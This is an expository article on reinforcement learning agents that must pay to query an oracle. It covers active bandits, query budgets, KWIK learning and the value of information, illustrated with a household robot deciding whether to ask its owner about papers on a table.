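# Reinforcement learning agents that must pay to question an oracle

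## Background: agents, oracles and the price of a question

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying things and receiving a numerical score, the reward, for what it does. Textbook versions hand the agent its reward at every step for nothing. Outside games and simulations, somebody or something has to produce that number: a person watches and judges, a laboratory runs a test, a larger model grades the result. Research on agents that question an oracle starts from this expense. The oracle is whatever answers the agent's questions, and each request for an answer is a query. Either every query costs the agent something or the agent may make only so many of them, so it has to decide whether this question, now, is worth asking. (Writers on AI safety also use "oracle" for an AI system that does nothing but answer people's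 questions; here the agent does the asking.)

### A robot, a table and an owner in the next room

Suppose a household robot clears the kitchen table every evening. It finds leaflets, receipts and occasionally a letter among the cups. It can throw each paper away, put it in a drawer, or go next door and ask its owner.

The usual mathematical model for such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* defines it with four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts. The robot's state is what lies on the table, where the robot stands and how full the bin is. The transition function includes the chance that a glass tips over when the robot reaches past it. The reward might be 1 point for throwing away a leaflet and minus 20 for throwing away a tax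 form. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent receives, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses these to define the action-value, or Q-value, which most algorithms try to estimate. Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. It can differ a good deal from the immediate reward. A robot that throws away a page of recipes, for example, may be rewarded now for clearing the table and penalized later when someone needs the recipes. A robot that knew the Q-values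 of the best policy could choose the action with the highest value in each state and would not need to learn anything more.

It doesn't know them, so it has to explore, which means taking actions whose worth it is unsure of to find out. An ordinary agent explores by acting, for example by throwing the letter away and observing what happens. A robot that can ask its owner can find out without throwing the letter away, but asking takes up the owner's time.

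To reason about this, the robot needs a belief state, which is a probability distribution over what it does not know. It might give a 70% probability to the owner regarding supermarket leaflets as rubbish and 30% to her collecting the coupons. Her answer would push one of these figures close to 100% but leave the table unchanged. Asking fits badly into the standard picture because it helps only by changing the robot's beliefs. An agent that plans as though its beliefs will never change will see the cost of a question but no benefit.

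### What the answer contains

Oracles differ in what they reveal. If the robot throws away a leaflet and asks its owner to rate that decision from one to ten, the answer is a reward. Active reinforcement learning studies agents that see their reward only when they pay for it. If the robot asks whether the dishwasher has finished, the answer describes the current state. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020) start from the observation that work ranging from medical treatment to scientific discovery offers several kinds of measurement, each with its own cost.

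An owner who finds scores hard to give may find it easier to watch two short recordings of the robot and pick the better one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robot locomotion by having non-experts compare pairs of short clips. The non-experts gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The robot can also ask the owner what she would do with the paper in its hand. She is then a mentor, an oracle that shows or takes an action it considers safe. Or the robot can ask for a fact missing from its instructions, such as whether "clear the table" included the papers.

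These answers have different limitations. A reward applies to one paper on one evening, so the robot must generalise from it. A comparison doesn't show whether the worse recording was slightly clumsy or disastrous. A mentor's action gives the robot something safe to do but doesn't explain why. The missing fact could show the robot what to do every evening from then on, but the robot must notice that the fact is missing before it can ask.

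### A price for each question, or a fixed number of them

A query cost subtracts an amount c from the agent's return each time it asks, without limiting how often it can ask. A clinic that pays for each blood test faces this kind of cost. A query budget lets the agent ask a fixed number of questions with no loss of return, after which the oracle stops answering. For example, a robot's owner might allow it three questions a week.

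When the robot has a limited budget of questions, the state must include the number left, k, to satisfy the Markov condition. Two evenings with identical receipts are different states if the robot has one question left on one evening and none on the other. Let V(s, k) be the best expected return from state s with k questions left. Asking leaves the robot with k − 1 questions instead of k. Apart from any benefit from the answer, this lowers its best expected return by V(s, k) − V(s, k − 1), where s is the state in which it continues. The robot should ask when the answer would raise its expected return by more than that difference.

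In an invented example, the robot has one question left and meets one doubtful paper each evening. An answer would be worth 2 points on half the evenings and 10 on the other half, and it helps only on the evening itself. The robot can tell which kind of evening it is. On the last evening it should always ask, since a leftover question is worth nothing, so the question is worth 6 points on average as that evening begins. One evening earlier, asking means giving up those 6 points, so the robot should ask about a 10-point paper but not a 2-point one. The question is therefore worth 8 points at the start of that evening (the average of 10 and 6). By the same reasoning, asking means giving up 8 points two evenings before the last, and 9 points three evenings before.

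The value of the last question therefore acts as a price, although nobody charges it. It rises with the number of evenings ahead and falls with the number of questions in hand. With two evenings left after tonight, a robot with one question should treat it as costing 8 points, while a robot with two should treat the first as costing 4. A constant price is simpler to plan with, but it limits the total only on average. At 5 points a question, the same robot would ask on every 10-point evening. Over four evenings, that means two questions on average, but anywhere from none to four.

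### Where the expense comes from

Most of the cost of a question is human labour. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) points out that people must work to produce the rewards an agent learns from, and that the standard formulation of reinforcement learning has no term for this work. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) gives the example of a clinical trial, where the rewards are patient outcomes and measuring them takes expensive medical tests. It adds that keeping a person on call to answer without delay is costly even if the agent never asks.

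In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a version of the problem called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward on only some episodes (an episode is one run of the task), but its performance counts on all of them. It can simply train on the scored episodes and discard the rest, but then it learns slowly. A better approach is to use the scored episodes to find easily observed signs of a good result. For example, a cleaning robot might learn that visible crumbs predict its owner's verdict, then use them to judge the episodes the owner didn't score. In the active form of the problem, the agent also chooses which episodes to have scored. An early application, *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, concerns robots that keep learning after deployment, where the reward may depend on things as hard to measure as the user's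 emotional state.

The same shortage has since appeared in the training of language models. In a common method, the model writes several attempts at a maths problem and is rewarded for those whose final answer matches the known one, so somebody has to supply a correct answer for every problem. *TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used 4,000 labelled problems, meaning ones with known answers, and 12,000 unlabelled ones. For each unlabelled problem, it treated the most frequent answer among the model's own attempts as correct. When that majority answer is wrong, training reinforces the mistake. *TRAPO* therefore kept only the unlabelled problems on which the model's agreement with its own majority answer changed over training much as its success rate did on the labelled problems. The resulting model beat one trained on 45,000 labelled problems on every benchmark tested. Without the selection,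 adding 3,000 unlabelled problems to 1,000 labelled ones raised accuracy by only 0.6%.

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MemReward*, had true rewards for only 20% of the attempts and trained a second network to predict the rest from similar problems. A model with 3 billion parameters reached 97.3% of the score it got with every attempt labelled, only slightly more than the roughly 96% it reached by training on the labelled 20% alone. The predictions helped a model half that size more, raising the figure from 89% to 96.6%. In neither study does the model choose which problems get a label, so neither measures what good questions would add.

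### Noticing that a question is needed

Before an agent can decide whether to ask a question, it has to notice that there is something to ask. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call this problem inductive ambiguity identification: training a system to detect cases that its training data leave undetermined, and to query the user only then. They illustrate it with an old parable about a network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, and the network learned to measure brightness. They also repeat a story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory trained a classifier to recognise types of bug on microscope slides. The slides for different types were prepared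 on different days, and the classifier sorted the bugs by the size of the bubbles on the slides.

Active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that a person should label, may not correct a learner that has picked up the wrong concept. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes a tank classifier that has learned to sort images by brightness and queries its oracle about borderline cases. It generates random pixels of middling brightness, the user labels them "not tanks", and the classifier ends up with a more exact threshold for the wrong concept. The useful question would have been "Which of these possible categories did you mean?", but the learner can ask it only if it keeps considering more than one explanation of its data.

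Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) formalized this as KWIK learning in *Knows What It Knows*. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, one of which is true. Inputs arrive one at a time, in an order an adversary may choose. For each input, the learner must either predict the output to within a tolerance ε or reply "I don't know", after which it observes the output, possibly with noise. A single prediction outside the tolerance makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must stay below δ. The number of "I don't know" replies must also stay under a bound, ideally one polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

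Older theories of learning either restrict the inputs or allow some mistakes. In the "probably approximately correct" model, all inputs come from one fixed distribution, and the learner must be accurate after an initial batch of labelled examples. In the mistake-bound model, the inputs can be anything, but the learner may be wrong a limited number of times. An agent cannot count on a fixed distribution, because its actions affect what it sees next. Even a limited number of mistakes may also be unacceptable.

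The simplest KWIK algorithm keeps a list of every hypothesis that fits the answers so far and predicts only when all of them agree. Suppose the robot considers three rules for what the owner throws away: crumpled paper, advertising, or anything more than a month old. It picks up a crumpled receipt from yesterday. The first rule predicts that the owner would throw it away and the other two predict that the owner would keep it, so the robot asks. The answer, "keep it", eliminates the first rule. Each question removes at least one hypothesis, so a robot with three rules asks at most twice. In an example from Li and colleagues, a bar owner wants to predict fights among 20 patrons, one of whom starts them while another, if present, prevents them. Memorising the result for each possible crowd could take over a million observations, whereas keeping a list of hypotheses takes fewer than 380.

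They also show what a learner can lose by guessing. An agent must find the lowest-cost route of three, where the cost of each stretch is a weighted sum of three known features and the weights are unknown. After one trip along the middle route, which costs 13, a standard regression can choose weights that fit every observation but predict a cost of 14 for the top route. The agent then takes the middle route forever. A KWIK learner identifies which costs are the same under all weights that fit its data. Because the cost of one stretch of the top route is not, the learner provisionally assumes that it is zero, tries the route, and discovers that the total is 12.

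These methods are hard to scale. When answers are noisy, learning a single probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 queries, by the bound in the same paper. Some problems that are easy for a learner allowed to make mistakes are impractical for a KWIK learner, which is not. If the true rule is that some subset of 40 yes-or-no conditions must all hold, a mistake-bound learner makes at most 41 errors, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of a million queries. Taylor and colleagues note that efficient algorithms exist only for simple hypothesis classes, such as small finite sets and linear functions of few variables, and that the useful guarantees hold only if one of the hypotheses is correct. If the owner follows a rule that isn't on the robot's list, the remaining hypotheses can agree with one another and be wrong. Large neural networks keep no such list, and their estimates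 of their own competence are a poor substitute. Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, cite research in which even the best language models misjudged their competence in more than one case in five.

Even where KWIK works, it limits the number of questions without accounting for how much each answer matters. The learner asks whenever its hypotheses make different predictions, so a robot built this way would walk next door to ask about a sweet wrapper as readily as about a passport.

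## Paying to see the reward, and why standard methods stop asking

Krueger and colleagues define active reinforcement learning by making one change to the ordinary problem. At each step t the agent chooses an action and also a number i_t, which is 1 if it wants to see the reward for that action and 0 if it doesn't. The environment produces a reward r_t and a next state either way. If i_t is 1, the agent sees r_t and pays the query cost c. If i_t is 0, it pays nothing and sees a blank. Its return is

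Σ (r_t − c · i_t)

The sum covers every step, so rewards the agent never saw count in full. A robot that throws away a tax form loses 20 points whether or not it asks for a rating, but it finds out about the loss only if it asks.

The definition assumes that answers arrive immediately and that the agent can ask only about its current step, not about earlier or hypothetical ones. Krueger and colleagues argue that the second restriction is natural when the person can see something that the agent's description of the state leaves out. For example, if a leaflet has a phone number scribbled on the back, a robot that doesn't register handwriting could not describe that leaflet to its owner later. An agent with a complete description could ask about steps it hasn't taken.

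### The bandit case

The simplest version has no changing state. In a multi-armed bandit, the agent repeatedly chooses among K actions, called arms, and each arm gives a reward drawn from its own fixed distribution. Schulze and Evans give the example of a trial of two cheap treatments in which having doctors judge whether a treatment worked costs £5,000 per patient. After 200 patients, the treatments' average results are almost the same, and the experimenters have to decide whether another assessment is worth £5,000.

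Bandit researchers score an agent by its regret, the reward it loses in comparison with always choosing the best arm. Krueger and colleagues add the cost of asking:

Regret(n) = E[ Σ (μ* − R_t + c · Q_t) ]

Here n is the number of rounds, which the agent knows in advance, μ* is the mean reward of the best arm, R_t is the reward in round t, and Q_t is 1 if the agent paid to see it in that round and 0 otherwise. Regret compares the agent with one that always picks the best arm and never asks, so every question adds c to the regret, however useful the answer.

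Suppose a success in the trial is worth £10,000. If we count a success as 1 point, the price of an assessment, c, is 0.5 points. One treatment works for 60% of patients and the other for 50%. With 1,000 patients, an agent that picks a treatment by coin flip and sticks with it has an expected regret of 50 points. An agent that pays for the first 100 assessments, half on each treatment, loses 5 points on the patients who got the worse treatment and 50 on the assessments. Even if it always identified the better treatment from those assessments, its total regret of 55 points would be slightly worse than the coin flip's. With 10,000 patients, the coin flip's expected regret rises to 500 points, while the paying agent's would still be 55.

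### A harder class of problem

Krueger and colleagues treat the active bandit as a problem in partial monitoring, the study of games in which the feedback after an action need not include its reward. An active bandit with K arms has 2K actions, since the agent can play each arm with or without observing its reward. Earlier work on partial monitoring sorted games with two possible outcomes into four classes by how the worst-case regret grows with the number of rounds, n. Regret stays at zero in trivial games and grows as n^(1/2) in easy games, n^(2/3) in hard games and n in hopeless games. Active bandits are hard, so their worst-case regret grows faster than that of ordinary bandits, which are easy.

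The reason is how much the agent loses in telling two similar arms apart. If their means differ by a gap Δ, the agent needs about 1/Δ² observations to detect the difference through the noise. In an ordinary bandit, each observation of the worse arm adds only Δ to the regret, so the whole test adds about 1/Δ. Skipping the test and choosing the wrong arm adds nΔ over n rounds. The agent does worst when these two amounts are equal, at Δ = n^(−1/2), where the regret is about n^(1/2).

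In an active bandit each observation costs c, even when the arms are nearly identical and a mistake would hardly matter. Telling apart two arms whose mean rewards differ by Δ therefore costs about c/Δ². Setting this equal to nΔ, the loss from playing the worse arm for all n rounds, shows that regret is largest when the gap is about (c/n)^(1/3), where it reaches about c^(1/3) n^(2/3). With c = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 464 points over 10,000 rounds, compared with 100 for an ordinary bandit, and 10,000 points over a million rounds, compared with 1,000. To halve its average loss per round, an active bandit algorithm needs eight times as many rounds, while an ordinary one needs four.

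*Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph et al., 2023) proved that no algorithm can improve on c^(1/3) n^(2/3) in the worst case. The proof uses a set of coins, all fair except one, whose chance of heads is higher by about (c/n)^(1/3). The learner scores a point for every head but must pay to see each result. If it pays to see too few results, it chooses nearly as it would if every coin were fair, so in most rounds it plays a fair coin. If it pays to see enough results to find the biased coin, it spends about as much as it would have lost by not finding it. The dependence on c was new, since earlier work on partial monitoring had treated the cost as a constant and studied only growth with n.

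### Ask first, then stop for good

The best policy in an active bandit asks to see the reward in every round up to some point, then never asks again. Krueger and colleagues reason that an agent that doesn't ask in one round enters the next with the same information and one fewer round in which to use it, so if asking wasn't worthwhile before, it isn't worthwhile now.

Tucker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the way such algorithms work. If an agent decides whether to ask using only what it has observed, then once it declines to ask, it observes nothing new and so never asks again. This argument covers only deterministic rules based on observations alone. A policy that flipped coins or counted rounds could stop asking and start again, and the argument doesn't settle whether that would help.

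Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026) proved in *The Price of Knowledge* that any policy can be rearranged to do all its asking first without raising its expected regret on any bandit. Suppose a policy pays to look in rounds 1, 5 and 9 and plays blind in the rest. The new policy plays the three paid rounds first, in their original order. It gets the same answers with the same probabilities, because the arms don't change over time and the blind rounds revealed nothing. It then picks one arm at random from the list of those the original policy would have played blind, and plays it in every remaining round. On average, this earns exactly what the original blind rounds earned. The proof depends on rounds being interchangeable. If the robot meets a different sort of paper every evening, or its owner's tastes drift, the rounds are no longer interchangeable, and an agent may have good reason to resume asking.

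How long the agent should keep asking depends on the query cost c. If c is zero, the problem is an ordinary bandit and the agent can ask every time. If c is large compared with the gaps between arms, the reward lost while testing arms is small compared with the cost of asking. The agent then faces a different known problem, best arm identification, where the only goal is to find a good arm with few observations. If c is larger still, the agent should never ask and should choose whichever arm looked best at the outset. An algorithm that keeps its losses low while learning seldom plays the arm that looks worse, so it gathers little evidence about that arm and risks settling on the wrong one. At moderate values of c, the agent therefore has to compromise between limiting its losses and identifying the best arm.

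### Steps that need no question

In a bandit, an agent gains nothing by playing an arm that looks inferior unless it pays to see the reward. When actions lead from one state to another, an action that looks inferior can be worth taking even without paying, because the agent sees the next state for free and can learn how the environment works. Krueger and colleagues note that in some environments the optimal agent explores the transitions first and pays to see a reward only once it knows which rewards could affect its choices.

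Many rewards can't affect an agent's decisions. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so any reward attached to that position is the same however well the agent plays. Krueger and colleagues call such states unavoidable, because the agent collects their rewards whatever it does.

Schulze and Evans built two small environments to isolate this point. In both, the agent knows where every action leads but not what reward it gives, and only one state, the fork, has more than one action. In Late Fork, the agent walks down a corridor and reaches the fork at the end. In Early Fork, it chooses at the start and then follows the branch it picked.

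In a five-step version of Late Fork, the return is r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + x if the agent goes one way at the end, and r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + y if it goes the other. The four corridor rewards cancel, leaving a difference of x − y, so the agent should pay to see only x and y. In a five-step version of Early Fork, the agent compares x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ with y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄ + y₅. Nothing cancels, so any of the ten rewards could change which branch is better, including those from the last four steps, where the agent has no decision to make.

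An agent that pays for every reward on one trip down each branch makes ten queries in either environment. In Early Fork it can use all ten answers, but in Late Fork it wastes eight queries, or 4 points if c is 0.5. An agent that pays only at states where it has a choice does well in Late Fork, but in Early Fork it sees only the first reward on each branch and misses the other eight. To decide whether to query a reward, the agent has to work out whether some choice, possibly several steps earlier, depends on it. Schulze and Evans tested a tree-search planner on a three-step Late Fork, and it queried at the fork but not at the two forced steps, even when it had to learn where the actions led.

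The advice to ignore unavoidable rewards assumes that one reward carries no information about another, which is true in these examples. The advice can fail when rewards resemble each other. Suppose every run of the robot's task begins with a supermarket leaflet that it has to put in a drawer. The rating for that step can't change what the robot does with that leaflet, but the robot may learn from it how the owner feels about leaflets further down the pile.

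### Why three standard methods never ask

Temporal-difference learning is the family of methods that includes Q-learning. It estimates Q-values by moving each estimate a little towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state. Applied to active reinforcement learning, it has two values to estimate for every ordinary action a in state s, one with a question and one without. Writing s′ for the next state and V(s′) for its value, these are

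Q(s, query, a) = E[r] − c + γ E[V(s′)]

Q(s, no query, a) = E[r] + γ E[V(s′)]

Asking doesn't affect the reward or the next state, so the two lines differ only by c. The learner's state describes the world but doesn't record answers, so V(s′) is the same whether or not the agent has just learned something vital. Asking is therefore worse by exactly c for every action in every state. As the learner's estimates improve, it avoids questions more consistently, including those it needed to ask many times.

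The programmer must also choose what reward to use in the update when the agent sees a blank. Filling in the agent's current estimate of the reward produces the difference of c described above. Recording the blank as zero is no better, because the agent then asks whenever it expects a reward larger than c, even if it already knows that reward well.

Random exploration doesn't fix the method. If the agent takes a random action on one step in ten, and half of its possible actions include a question, it asks on 5% of steps. That rate is the same at the fork and in the corridor, and from the first day to the thousandth, regardless of what the agent still needs to know. With c = 1, the agent loses 500 points to these questions over 10,000 steps.

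Optimism fails for another reason. An optimistic agent assumes that each uncertain reward is as high as the evidence allows and acts accordingly. Suppose that, of the two treatments, A is known to work for 60% of patients, while B could work for anywhere from 20% to 90% and actually works for 40%. In an ordinary bandit, the optimistic agent assumes B works for 90% and tries it. Each trial reveals the result, so the agent lowers its estimate as patients fail to recover and eventually switches to A.

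In an active bandit, the agent again assumes that B succeeds 90% of the time. On that assumption, giving B is worth 0.9 without an assessment and 0.9 − c with one, so the agent doesn't pay for the assessment. It doesn't see the outcome, so its range for B's success rate stays at 20% to 90%, and it treats the next patient the same way. Over 10,000 patients it loses 2,000 successes. Its regret grows in proportion to n, as in the hopeless class, although regret of order n^(2/3) is possible in this problem.

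Thompson sampling replaces the most favourable assumption with a random one. The agent draws a possible world from its belief state, with likelier worlds drawn more often, and follows the best policy for that world. This works well in an ordinary bandit, because an uncertain arm is best in some of the draws, so the agent tries it and learns from the results. In an active bandit, the agent never asks, because the rewards are known in every world it draws, and asking would then incur the query cost with no benefit. If B beats A in 40% of the draws, the agent gives B to 40% of patients indefinitely, because its beliefs never change. In the example, this loses 800 successes per 10,000 patients. In an environment with several states, both optimism and Thompson sampling would still learn where actions lead, since the agent sees that without asking, but they would learn nothing about the rewards.

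In ordinary reinforcement learning, every action brings information, so none of the three methods needs a way to value it. Krueger and colleagues also rule out index strategies, which calculate a score for each arm from that arm alone and play the arm with the highest score. The choice between two arms can depend on the value of a third, which neither arm's score includes.

What is missing shows up if the belief state b becomes part of the state. Write b⁺ for the agent's beliefs after it has seen the answer. Leaving aside what it learns from the transition, which it gets in either case, the difference between asking and not asking is then

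−c + γ (E[V(s′, b⁺)] − V(s′, b))

The term in brackets is what the answer adds to the agent's expected return from the next step onwards. For an agent without memory, this term is zero, leaving only the −c.

### Standard methods with a separate rule for asking

In a bandit, an agent can get by without calculating that term at every step. Since the best policy asks for a while and then stops, a standard method can go on choosing the arms as long as something else decides when the asking ends. Tucker and colleagues built their Fixed-N algorithm on this idea. Take an ordinary algorithm whose regret after n observed rounds is at most C√n for some constant C, and whose average loss per round gets no worse when the observations stop. Let it see the first n rewards and none after that. Over T rounds, its regret including the cost of asking is at most

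cn + CT/√n

The first part grows with the number of questions n, and the second shrinks. The total is smallest at n = (CT/2c)^(2/3), where it is proportional to c^(1/3) T^(2/3), the best possible rate. With C = c = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the algorithm asks 292 questions and its total regret is at most 877. If the price c rises to 8, it asks a quarter as many questions and this bound doubles.

Fixed-N sets the number of questions in advance, so it asks just as many when one arm is obviously better. Tucker and colleagues also tried asking until one arm was clearly ahead, using UCB, the best-known optimistic bandit algorithm. This did about as badly as asking in every round, because UCB soon concentrates on the better arm and rarely tries the other, so it never collects enough evidence to rule the weaker arm out. Their Worth-it-Width algorithm instead observes either the leading arm or its most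 plausible rival, whichever it has observed less often. It also stops asking, even if it hasn't identified the better arm, once the most it could still lose per round falls below a threshold proportional to (c/T)^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Below that threshold, picking the wrong arm reduces the total return less than asking enough questions to identify the right one. Without this threshold, the algorithm performed much worse when the two arms were close.

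The T^(2/3) rate is for the least favourable gap at each run length, and the rate for a fixed problem is better. *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) presented an algorithm that makes on the order of log T queries and adapts that number to the problem. An earlier algorithm for bandits with a fixed query budget always used the whole budget, even when it didn't need to.

Schur and colleagues showed that in a long run, with rewards of variance 1, the regret is at least 2 log T multiplied by a sum over the arms. Each inferior arm adds (Δ + c)/Δ², and the best arm adds c/Δ² for the smallest gap, because confirming that it is the best also takes paid observations. For two arms with a gap of 0.1 and c = 1, the sum is 210, compared with 10 if observations were free, so the minimum regret is 21 times as high. This result holds only in the limit of long runs. At 10,000 rounds the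 formula gives nearly 3,900 points, but playing the wrong arm every time would lose only 1,000, so an agent with so few rounds does better to guess.

They also let the price vary from arm to arm. Checking a short factual answer from a language model is cheap, while checking a long mathematical derivation takes an expert. If the rewards of similar arms are related, the agent can learn about an expensive arm by paying to observe cheap ones nearby. One of their algorithms, C3-GP, favours such observations. In simulations, its regret stayed almost level as a few arms became much more expensive to observe, while the regret of Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width rose. The comparison somewhat favours C3-GP, because the other two algorithms assume a single price and the experimenters gave them the highest one. With equal prices and unrelated arms, the new bound still improves on that of Tucker and colleagues,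 growing with the cube root of the number of arms instead of the two-thirds power. For 50 arms, that is a factor of 3.7 instead of 13.6. It is not known whether the bound is the best possible when arms are related.

### When the rounds differ

All these results assume that each arm's rewards always come from the same distribution. Seldin, Bartlett and colleagues (2014), in *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations*, had already studied the opposite extreme, in which an adversary sets the rewards each round. Their learner may pay to see the rewards of any arms, including those it did not play. The worst-case regret still grows as c^(1/3) T^(2/3), so the extra regret from paid observations doesn't come from having to play an arm to observe it. As c falls to zero, this term vanishes, leaving one of order T^(1/2).

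A learner facing an adversary must keep paying to ask, because if it stopped it would miss any later change. In a stable environment, that would be a waste. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (Tsuchiya and Ito, 2024) gives an algorithm that handles both cases without knowing in advance which one applies. *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) extends the result to contextual bandits, where the agent sees a description of the situation before it acts, as a website knows something about a visitor before it recommends an article. The regret of these contextual algorithms grows as T^(2/3) in the worst case and only as log T, or a power of log T, when the environment is stable. The algorithms need to know exactly how often each kind of situation occurs, which a website would have to estimate.

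When an agent should ask also depends on the context. It may need to ask nothing about a familiar visitor and several questions about an unusual one a minute later. Tucker and colleagues proposed a rule in which the agent keeps an upper bound, updated every round, on how much it could lose per round from then on. The agent works out how far this bound would fall if it saw the current reward, multiplies the fall by the number of rounds left, and asks to see the reward when the result exceeds c. If rewards are a weighted sum of the context's features, the agent can calculate the fall before seeing the reward, because how much an observation narrows the uncertainty depends on the features and not on the reward.

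They tested the rule on records from Yahoo's front page, which on each visit had shown an article picked at random from 20. The rule did as well as a regression fitted in advance to all the data at no charge for labels. Fixed-N did worse because it bought more answers than it needed. However, the rule has no proven regret rate. The bound it relies on covers the least familiar context that could turn up, so an agent that follows the rule may pay to reduce its uncertainty about visitors who never come.

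## What an answer is worth before it is given

To decide whether an answer is worth its price, an agent must estimate, before seeing the answer, how much it will improve the agent's later choices. Decision theorists call this improvement the value of information. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) traces the idea through several fields, including health risk management and the economics of buyers searching for the best price.

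Suppose the household robot is again holding a supermarket leaflet. There is a 70% chance that the leaflet is rubbish and a 30% chance that someone wants its coupons. Throwing it away earns 1 point if it is rubbish and loses 2 points if someone wants the coupons. Putting it in the drawer earns nothing either way.

The robot first works out what it would do without asking. Throwing the leaflet away is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 points on average, and putting it in the drawer is worth 0, so it would throw it away. It then finds the best action after each answer its owner could give. If she says "rubbish", it will throw the leaflet away and earn 1 point. If she says "coupons", it will use the drawer and earn nothing. The first answer has a probability of 70% and the second 30%, so the robot expects to earn 0.7 points with an answer. The answer is therefore worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 points, and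 the robot should ask if the query cost is lower than that.

In general,

VOI = Σ_z P(z) · max_a E[U(a) | z] − max_a E[U(a)]

Here z is a possible answer, P(z) is the probability the agent currently assigns to it, and U(a) is the return from action a. If the agent has a series of decisions ahead, a stands for a whole policy.

This quantity is called the expected value of perfect information when the answer removes all of the agent's uncertainty, as the owner's does. Most answers remove only some of it, and the same formula then gives the expected value of sample information. Suppose the owner is out and the robot can only ask her flatmate, who is right 80% of the time. The flatmate will say "rubbish" with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. After that answer, the probability that the leaflet is rubbish rises to 90%, and throwing it away is worth 0.71 on average. After "coupons", the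 probability falls to 37% and throwing the leaflet away would lose 0.89 on average, so the robot puts it in the drawer. The robot therefore expects 0.62 × 0.71 = 0.44 points if it asks, which is 0.34 more than if it doesn't, so the flatmate's answer is worth 0.34. At a price of 0.5, the robot should ask the owner but not the flatmate.

The robot's two possible beliefs after asking, 90% and 37%, average to its original 70% when weighted by the probability of each answer. The same holds for any question. The probability of an answer, multiplied by the probability of a hypothesis given that answer, is the probability of both together. Adding this up over all the answers gives the original probability of the hypothesis. If an agent expected an answer to raise its confidence in a hypothesis on average, it would already have reason to be more confident in it.

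So asking can't make throwing the leaflet away look better on average. If the robot threw it away after either answer, it would still expect 0.1 points. The whole gain of 0.34 comes from the 38% of cases in which the robot puts it in the drawer instead and avoids an expected loss of 0.89.

### Free answers

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that an agent which maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it acts. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reduces the proof to a fact about the order of two operations:

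Σ_z P(z) · max_a E[U(a) | z] ≥ max_a Σ_z P(z) · E[U(a) | z]

On the left, the agent chooses the best action for each answer, while on the right it must choose one action for all of them. The agent on the left could also take that one action after every answer, so the left side can't be smaller. Because the agent's beliefs after an answer, averaged over the possible answers, equal its beliefs before asking, the right side is the value of acting without asking. The two sides are equal only if a single action is best after every possible answer.

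Good had predecessors. Skyrms describes two manuscript pages from the 1920s in which the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to a neglected argument that Hosiasson published in 1931. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to agents that an observation makes more confident of something but not certain of it.

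The theorem needs conditions, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its conclusion "clearly false" without them. One condition is that making the observation doesn't change the situation. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When Abbott asks at the crucial moment whether he is sure it is dry, Costello replies that he lit it earlier to check. According to what Wheeler describes as Bayesian lore, such exceptions always involve a hidden cost of learning, here the used match.

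The agent must also be certain that it will use the answer well. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. Skyrms also imagines someone who draws the right conclusion from the evidence but compulsively picks the worst action. Neither has reason to want free information. A robot with a faulty learning rule also draws wrong conclusions from what it observes, although, unlike the prisoner, it may not expect to.

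The last condition is that the agent values an action for what it causes, as Good assumed. The theorem fails in evidential decision theory, where an agent rates an action by how welcome the news would be that it had taken it. Skyrms uses Newcomb's problem, in which an experimenter has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if she predicted that the subject would take that box and leave a transparent one containing $1,000. The experimenter offers a free look inside the opaque box. An evidential agent knows that once it has looked, it will take both boxes whatever it saw. Taking both boxes is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so the agent would presumably refuse to look.

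For an agent that meets the conditions, the theorem guarantees that an answer's value is at least zero, but not that the answer is worth paying for. Some answers are worth exactly zero. The robot prefers to throw the leaflet away whenever the probability of rubbish is above two thirds. If the flatmate is right only 53% of the time, "coupons" lowers that probability from 70% to about 67.4%, and the robot still throws the leaflet away. The same is true at any accuracy between 50% and about 54%, so the flatmate's answer is worth zero in that range.

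### When the first answer changes nothing

A robot that can ask an unreliable flatmate only one question is right not to ask it, but an agent that can keep asking may be wrong to skip a question that is worthless on its own, because several answers together can change what it does.

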